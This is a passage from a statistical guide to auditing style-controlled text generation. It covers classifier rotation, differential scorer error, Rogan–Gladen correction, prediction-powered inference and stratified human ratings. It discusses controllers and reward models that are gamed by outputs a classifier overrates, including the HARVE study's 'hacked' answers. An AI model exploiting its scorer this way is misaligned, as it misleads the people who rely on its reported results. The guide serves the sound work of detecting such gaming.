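Rotating classifiers during training does not stop the controller from learning errors that all of them share. If each training step uses one of five classifiers at random, the average reward is the mean of the five scores, the same as an averaging ensemble would give. Rotation makes more sense for the reported score. Once a scoring classifier has influenced a decision, the team can move it to development use and score the next version with a new one. As with any change of classifier, the team then has to rescore the saved outputs of earlier versions.

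**Retraining on the controller's failures** means collecting outputs that the classifier accepts but readers reject, correcting their labels, and adding them to the training data before training the classifier again. The best available evidence comes from reward models. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,203 pairs of a good answer and a "hacked" one, which looks like the good answer but contains a specific flaw. They fine-tuned eight reward models on ordinary preference data mixed with fewer than 200 of these pairs. On the kinds of flaw they targeted, the models' preference for the good answer rose by only about 7 points on average (range 2 to 17). Training on more pairs might have produced larger gains.

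Their own method, which edits the reward model's final layer to remove directions associated with the flaws, gained more than 20 points. But four of the eight models got slightly worse on answers whose polished writing hides a flaw, a category the method did not target. Fixing the exploits an auditor has found is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist others.

Retraining the classifier on one controller's failures also makes the comparison unfair, because the classifier will then detect those failures more reliably than the failures of other methods. The auditor should collect failures from every method in the comparison for retraining, and compute the final score on different outputs.

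### Twelve systems under one protocol

*A Comparative Study* is also the fullest check on how published control scores hold up under new scorers. Its researchers reran 12 systems with their original settings on four sets of prompts, with three random seeds and the same rules for cleaning up the output. They covered sentiment, topic and required keywords, but not formality. For six systems, they could compare the average of three classifiers with a score from the original paper on the same prompts:

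| System and property | First published | Common protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG, sentiment | 99.7% | 91.6% |
| DExperts, sentiment | 95.4% | 50.5% |
| DisCup, sentiment | 94.3% | 92.2% |
| BOLT, sentiment | 80.1% | 64.9% |
| PPLM, sentiment | 78.8% | 82.2% |
| CAT-PAW, sentiment | 52.1% | 65.2% |
| Prior CTG, topic | 97.8% | 89.7% |
| CAT-PAW, topic | 49.1% | 76.5% |

Five of the eight scores fell and three rose. The correlation between the published and new scores is only 0.31, largely because of DExperts. Without it, the correlation is about 0.74, and the average score rises slightly, from 78.8% to 80.3%.

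DExperts probably did not score as it did by exploiting a classifier. All three classifiers put its outputs within a point of 50%, which is chance for positive against negative. Text that had exploited one classifier would normally keep some sentiment that the others could detect. We would expect scores this close to chance if the control signal had no effect in the rerun, perhaps because the setup differed.

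The rises are also hard to explain as Goodhart failures, since removing a guiding classifier's bias should lower scores. They show how much a score depends on the classifier and the details of generation. For example, PPLM scored 78.8% in its own paper and 82.2% under the common protocol, but it scored only about 58% to 61% on prompts from the same source with the outside classifier used for Mix and Match. Copying one of these numbers into a results table could make a new method look 20 points better or worse than PPLM.

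An auditor should therefore rerun the baselines where possible. A baseline whose score falls to chance needs debugging before anyone draws a conclusion from it. The scores for Prior CTG and BOLT fell by between 8 and 15 points, and their original scores are the most likely to have been inflated, but the study collected no human ratings to show whether the original or the lower score is closer to the truth.

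## Collect human ratings and correct the comparison

An auditor needs human ratings to tell whether a gap between two methods is a difference in style, however many automatic scores are available. Ratings are expensive, so an auditor will usually have a few hundred for many thousands of outputs. Auditors often use these ratings to compute the classifier's overall accuracy and report it next to the results.

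Overall accuracy is not enough for a comparison, because an accurate classifier can still misjudge one method's outputs more often than another's. This is called *differential error*. A controller that has learned to produce texts the classifier overrates will produce more of them than the baseline does, so the auditor has to estimate the classifier's errors separately for each method.

### Two equal methods with unequal scores

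Suppose a baseline and a steered model both produce formal text 60% of the time. The classifier's *sensitivity*, the share of formal texts it accepts, is 0.90 for both. Its *specificity*, the share of informal texts it rejects, is 0.90 for the baseline but only 0.60 for the steered model, perhaps because steering adds stock phrases that the classifier overrates. The two scores are then

baseline: 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.58

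steered: 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.70

The steered model appears to lead by 12 points, and none of the lead is real.

To recover the true share θ, write the same sum with symbols, where *Se* is sensitivity and *Sp* is specificity:

score = θ · Se + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp) = (Se + Sp − 1)θ + (1 − Sp)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (score + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way for LLM judges. In the example, it works only if each method gets its own specificity:

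| | Baseline | Steered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's score | 58% | 70% | 12 points |
| Corrected with each method's own specificity | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| Corrected with a pooled specificity of 0.75 | 51% | 69% | 18 points |

The pooled correction makes the false gap worse because it applies the same error rates to both methods. The term 1 − *Sp* then cancels when we subtract one corrected score from the other, so the corrected gap is the gap in scores divided by *Se* + *Sp* − 1. This denominator, known as Youden's *J*, is at most 1 and is positive for any classifier better than chance, so the correction can never shrink a gap. The division restores a true gap that equal error rates have shrunk, but it also enlarges a false gap caused by unequal error rates.

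*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of this on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the LLM judge scored it 12.7 points lower. The judge's *J* was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind. Using separate error rates put Gemma only 0.2 points behind, but the interval ran from 63 points behind to 53 ahead. It was this wide because the correction divides by *J*, which magnifies sampling error in the ratings when *J* is close to zero.

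On mathematics questions, where the two models were practically tied, there was no detectable difference between the judge's error rates for the two models. Applying the same correction to both still produced a false gap of 8.9 points. Finding no significant difference in error rates therefore doesn't justify pooling them.

### A good scorer and a distorted comparison

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) is the most direct recent demonstration, although it compares prompts rather than style controllers. Six models answered questions about 180 nonexistent films, cities and scientists. Follow-up prompts then pressured the models in different ways, and an automatic scorer labelled whether each reply made an unsupported claim.

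For each prompt, the scorer's *signed error* is the amount by which it over- or understates the rate of such claims:

b = (false-positive rate)(1 − θ) − (false-negative rate)θ

The error in a comparison is the difference between the two systems' signed errors. In the formality example, the signed errors are −0.02 for the baseline and +0.10 for the steered model. Their difference, 0.12, accounts for the whole 12 points.

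In a balanced audit of 288 replies, the scorer had an F1 of 0.916, which most researchers would accept without further checks. But its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another. With only 48 replies per prompt, chance could explain much of that spread (p = 0.11).

The second audit is more convincing because it covers the same 300 combinations of model and question under every prompt. According to the scorer, telling a model that it surely knew the answer raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points over a neutral prompt. According to the reference rater, the increase was 2.3 points (interval −3.2 to 7.8), so the scorer overstated the effect by 7.0 points (interval 1.3 to 12.8). Two other comparisons kept their direction in the reference ratings, though one shrank from 11.3 points to 7.0.

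The reference raters in this study were LLMs, so the study does not show whether the scorer or the second measure is closer to human judgement. It does show that the disagreement between them can depend on the condition.

Crayton also tried the Rogan–Gladen correction with separate error rates for each prompt, estimated from the 48 replies. This reduced the gap from 11.3 points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7, which is too wide to support any claim. For one catalogue of films, *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated specificity from only three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

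### False alarms after detoxification

The best-known evidence that a classifier's reliability can depend on the intervention comes from research on toxicity. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) tested three ways to make a language model less toxic: removing toxic documents from its training data, filtering its outputs with a BERT classifier, and steering it with PPLM. The results were scored with Perspective API, which had also been used to choose the training documents to remove, so the evaluation of that method was partly circular.

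Welbl and colleagues then collected human ratings of 300 continuations per setting, with at least three raters for each. Because detoxified models rarely produce high-scoring text, they sorted the outputs into four score ranges and oversampled the high ones, drawing 15% of each sample from scores of 0.75 and above and another 15% from 0.5 to 0.75. They later weighted the ratings to correct for the oversampling.

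On average, the raters agreed that detoxification worked, and methods with lower classifier scores mostly had lower human toxicity ratings too. But Welbl and colleagues reported in their summary for DeepMind that, among continuations scoring above 0.75, the average human toxicity rating fell almost to zero as the interventions grew stronger, while the average classifier score stayed around 0.85. After strong detoxification, most texts the classifier flagged were false alarms. For example, one text with a score of 0.90 described a beer as "a refreshing brew with a hint of spiciness".

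It is tempting to conclude that detoxification broke the classifier, but constant error rates can produce the same pattern. Suppose a classifier always flags 90% of toxic texts and 2% of harmless ones. If 10% of the texts are toxic, 17% of the flagged ones are false alarms. If detoxification lowers the toxic share to 0.5%, 82% of the flagged texts are false alarms, although the classifier behaves exactly as before. A rising share of false alarms is therefore weak evidence of differential error. The auditor needs the error rates themselves. (For the strongest combination of methods, the top score range also contained only three rated texts.)

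A smaller result in the same paper is harder to explain this way. Welbl and colleagues prompted a detoxified model with tweets in African-American English and in White-aligned English. The classifier flagged at least one of 25 generated texts as toxic for 22% of the African-American English prompts and 14% of the White-aligned English prompts. Human raters gave the two groups average toxicity ratings of 0.02 and 0.04, respectively. The human ratings did not show the classifier's gap, but 100 texts per group were too few to rule out a small one, and the two measures are not on the same scale.

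In this study, false alarms made the detoxified models look more toxic than they were. A developer who kept optimising would mostly be removing harmless text. Some of that text would probably be about gay people, since 30.2% of one detoxified model's texts with a score above 0.5 contained the word "gay", compared with 4.1% for the original model.

### A ranking that survived

Human ratings do not always overturn a circular result. They did not overturn the probe score in *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, for example. To check that score, the artist behind the project read 182 passages, shuffled and shown without context. Of these, 156 were generated and 26 came from Conrad's novella. The artist rated all but four of the passages, and those four were generated.

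Adaptive steering beat prompting by almost the same margin in the artist's ratings as in the probe's scores. With the probe's scores, the correlation with the planned storm intensity was 0.96 for adaptive steering and 0.36 for prompting, a gap of 0.60. With the artist's ratings, the correlations were 0.88 and 0.29, a gap of 0.59. If the rated passages were spread evenly over the study's four methods, each correlation from the artist's ratings is based on about 38 passages. The rough 95% intervals would then be 0.78 to 0.94 for adaptive steering and −0.03 to 0.56 for prompting. These don't overlap, so the ranking holds even with so few passages.

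The evidence is limited because the artist was the only rater and had also supplied the ratings that trained the probe. The check shows that the probe learned this person's idea of a storm, which other readers might not share. The artist's new ratings of Conrad's passages correlated at 0.74 with the ones made earlier in context, so even this rater was only moderately consistent.

The ratings also covered only intensity. An LLM judge classified 58% of the passages from adaptive steering as degenerate, compared with 44% for prompting, 50% with no steering, and 65% for steering without the probe. Some of the control came from these degenerate passages. When the researchers added a second probe to reject degenerate candidates, the correlation with the planned curve fell from 0.96 to 0.79, partly because passages where the story had wandered away from the ship had sometimes counted as "calm".

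### Draw the sample

For a comparison of two formality controllers, the auditor can proceed as follows:

1. Write down the claim, the question for the raters, and the smallest gap that would matter. The question should match the claim.
2. Generate text from the same prompts or source sentences with both methods.
3. Divide each method's outputs into groups, or *strata*, by classifier score. Record what share of the outputs each stratum contains, and draw texts at random within it.
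4. Remove method names, control strengths and scores. Shuffle everything into one list, and give each rater the same number of texts from each method.
5. Average the ratings within each stratum, then combine the averages using the recorded shares.

Researchers should also decide in advance what would make the classifier unusable. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) required their scorer for detecting memorised code to pass a check against human labels before they would use its results to settle a hypothesis. The scorer failed, and they left the hypotheses unresolved. But their plan didn't set a minimum sensitivity, so a closer result could have been disputed.

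Raters must not see the classifier's verdict or be told which method produced each text. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labelling form displayed the automatic judge's verdict, which biases raters towards agreeing with it and makes the judge look better. Raters may also recognise a method from the text itself, for example if every steered output opens with "I would like to express". To check for this, the auditor can ask raters at the end to guess which texts came from the same system, and then report how often they were right.

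**Stratifying by score** makes the estimate more accurate for a fixed number of ratings. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* by hiding the human labels in existing datasets and revealing only those that a sampling plan selected. In all eight of their tests on preference data, the squared error of the estimate was 7% to 62% higher without score strata than with ten strata, each sampled in proportion to its size. Fewer strata are better when labels are scarce. With 100 labels and 40 strata, most strata received only two labels each, and halving the number of strata reduced the error.

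A more ambitious plan collects fewer ratings in strata where the classifier is confident. On data about whether a system's answers were supported by their sources, its effect on squared error ranged from a 50% reduction to a 72% increase. In the worst case, the scores in the top stratum were almost 1, so the plan cut that stratum from 25 ratings to 5, but people had accepted only 77% of the answers there. A controller exploiting its classifier would produce the same pattern, so a style audit should give the top stratum at least its proportional share of ratings.

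The auditor may still want a separate sample of suspicious texts to look for exploits, but must not use it to estimate error rates. For one of Crayton's prompts, 63% of the scorer's flags were correct in a sample enriched with difficult cases, compared with 97% in the balanced sample.

### Work out how many ratings to collect

Return to the two methods that are both formal 60% of the time, and suppose that the classifier has scored a very large number of outputs from each. Raters read 100 accepted and 100 rejected texts per method:

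| | Share of the method's outputs | Raters judge formal |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, accepted by the classifier | 58% | 93 of 100 |
| Baseline, rejected | 42% | 14 of 100 |
| Steered, accepted | 70% | 77 of 100 |
| Steered, rejected | 30% | 20 of 100 |

The estimates are 0.58 × 0.93 + 0.42 × 0.14 = 59.8% for the baseline and 0.70 × 0.77 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 59.9% for the steered model. Without the weights, the steered model's estimate would be 48.5%, because the sample contains a much larger share of rejected texts than the model's real output does.

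If *w* is a stratum's share, *r* the proportion that raters judge formal and *n* the number of ratings, the standard error of each estimate is

SE = √(Σ w² r(1 − r) / n)

This gives standard errors of 2.1 points for the baseline and 3.2 for the steered model. The difference has a standard error of √(2.1² + 3.2²) ≈ 3.8 points, so its 95% interval is 0.1 ± 7.4 points. These 400 ratings are enough to reject the classifier's 12-point lead, but not to detect a true 5-point lead for either model. Narrowing the interval to ±3 points would take about 2,500 ratings.

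The formula treats the texts as independent. If several outputs share a prompt, the auditor can instead use a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples whole prompts and recomputes the gap each time. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) resampled whole papers because reviews of the same paper are related. It also redrew the classifier's sensitivity and specificity in each round, so that the interval for a Rogan–Gladen estimate included the uncertainty in both.

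#### The correction can cost more than it saves

The auditor could instead draw 200 random texts per method, use the ratings to estimate sensitivity and specificity, and apply the Rogan–Gladen formula. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the result:

Var(θ) = [score(1 − score)/n + (1 − θ)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

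Here *n* is the number of texts the classifier has scored, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of rated texts that are informal and formal. With 80 informal and 120 formal texts per method and a very large *n*, the interval for the difference is ±11.9 points. Averaging the same 400 ratings without the classifier would give ±9.6 points.

The correction does worse here because it uses the ratings only to estimate the classifier's error rates and ignores their direct evidence of how often each method produces formal text. It is useful when the error rates come from an earlier set of ratings and still hold for the new texts. Lee and colleagues show that the estimator then stays unbiased even if the new texts have a different share of good ones. But a new controller can change the error rates, and then the old ratings no longer apply.

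### Combine few ratings with many scores

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) uses both the ratings and the scores. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains the method for automatic metrics in general. For one controller, the estimate is

estimate = λ × (average score of the unrated outputs) + average of (rating − λ × score) over the rated outputs

where λ sets how much weight the classifier gets. Suppose the classifier accepts 70% of the steered model's outputs. Raters read a random 200 and judge 59% formal, and the classifier accepts 68% of these same 200. With λ = 1, the estimate is 70 + (59 − 68) = 61%. The classifier accepted slightly fewer of the sampled texts than of the rest, which suggests that the sample contained slightly too few formal ones, so the estimate moves up from 59%.

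The classifier's bias enters both terms and cancels, so the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the classifier is badly wrong. This requires the rated texts to be a random sample of the outputs of the method being scored. Ratings of the baseline's outputs cannot correct the steered model's score, for the same reason that pooled error rates cannot.

A good choice of λ reduces the variance. When the classifier has scored many more texts than people have rated, Fiedler gives the best value as approximately

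λ = θ(1 − θ)(Se + Sp − 1) / (score(1 − score))

In the example, this is 0.79 for the baseline and 0.57 for the steered model, where the classifier is less reliable. For a useless classifier it is 0, and the estimate becomes the plain average of the ratings, whereas the Rogan–Gladen formula would divide by zero.

| Use of 400 ratings in the example | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | ±11.9 points |
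| Average of the ratings, ignoring the classifier | ±9.6 points |
| Equal numbers of accepted and rejected texts, weighted | ±7.4 points |
| PPI with the best λ | ±7.1 points |

PPI and stratified sampling perform almost equally well because they use the same information. Liu and colleagues also found this on real data, though none of it concerned style. After they had sampled from ten score strata, the best possible linear correction reduced the squared error by only another 1% to 5%. They recommend starting with proportional sampling and a weighted human average, which is also easier for an auditor to explain. PPI is the better choice when the ratings have already been collected without stratification.

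In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI restored the right sign but estimated Gemma's lead at 14.9 points when the true lead was 4.8. The interval, 5.9 to 23.7, excluded the true lead. When a judge is that poor on one method's outputs, collecting more human ratings helps more than improving the formula.

Most versions of PPI also assume that the sampling plan was fixed in advance, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out. An auditor who uses the first ratings to choose which texts to rate next needs special methods. When Liu and colleagues tested one adaptive sampling procedure, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value only 75% to 91% of the time.

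### When raters disagree about style

Readers often disagree about formality. The ratings from Lai and colleagues' two raters, for example, had a correlation of 0.52. Some of this disagreement comes from unclear instructions. Welbl and colleagues list the cases that confused their toxicity raters, including sarcasm, quotations of toxic text, and passages with too little context. Similar cases will come up in a formality study, such as a formal report that quotes a text message, or polite wording with an emoji at the end. A pilot on about 30 texts will reveal most of them. The auditor can then revise the instructions, and should leave the pilot ratings out of the result.

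Disagreement that remains after this is part of the result. If the raters are equally noisy on both methods, their noise shrinks a true gap but cannot create one. With a fixed budget of *N* ratings and *k* raters per text, the variance of a method's average is

(k × variance between texts + variance between raters) / N

which is smallest at *k* = 1. To estimate a gap, it is therefore better to rate more texts once than fewer texts several times, as long as every rater sees both methods equally often. A subset with two or more ratings per text is still necessary to measure the disagreement.

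But rater mistakes distort the classifier's measured error rates, because a rater's mistake looks like a mistake by the classifier. Suppose raters who are wrong 10% of the time check a perfect classifier. If 60% of a method's texts are formal, the classifier's specificity will appear to be 86%. If 90% are formal, it will appear to be 50%, since half of the texts the raters call informal are formal texts they misjudged. An auditor could mistake this drop for differential error. Taking the majority of three independent raters cuts their error rate to 2.8% and raises the apparent specificity in the second case to 79%.

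Texts that nobody can rate should stay in the comparison. If steering produces 20 unreadable outputs and the baseline produces none, dropping them improves the steered model's average. The auditor can count them as failures, report their number for each method, and show whether the conclusion depends on them. The same goes for "not sure" answers if one method gets more of them.

To check whether disagreement between raters could change the conclusion, the auditor can count how many labels would have to change to erase the gap. In Crayton's second audit, which used 600 labels per comparison, 7 changes would have erased the 2.3-point gap and 50 would have erased the largest gap, of 16.7 points. The two raters disagreed on almost 5% of all labels, or about 28 in 600. That many disagreements could have erased the smaller gap if they had all shifted it in the same direction, but they did not,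 since the second rater also found a gap of 2.3 points.
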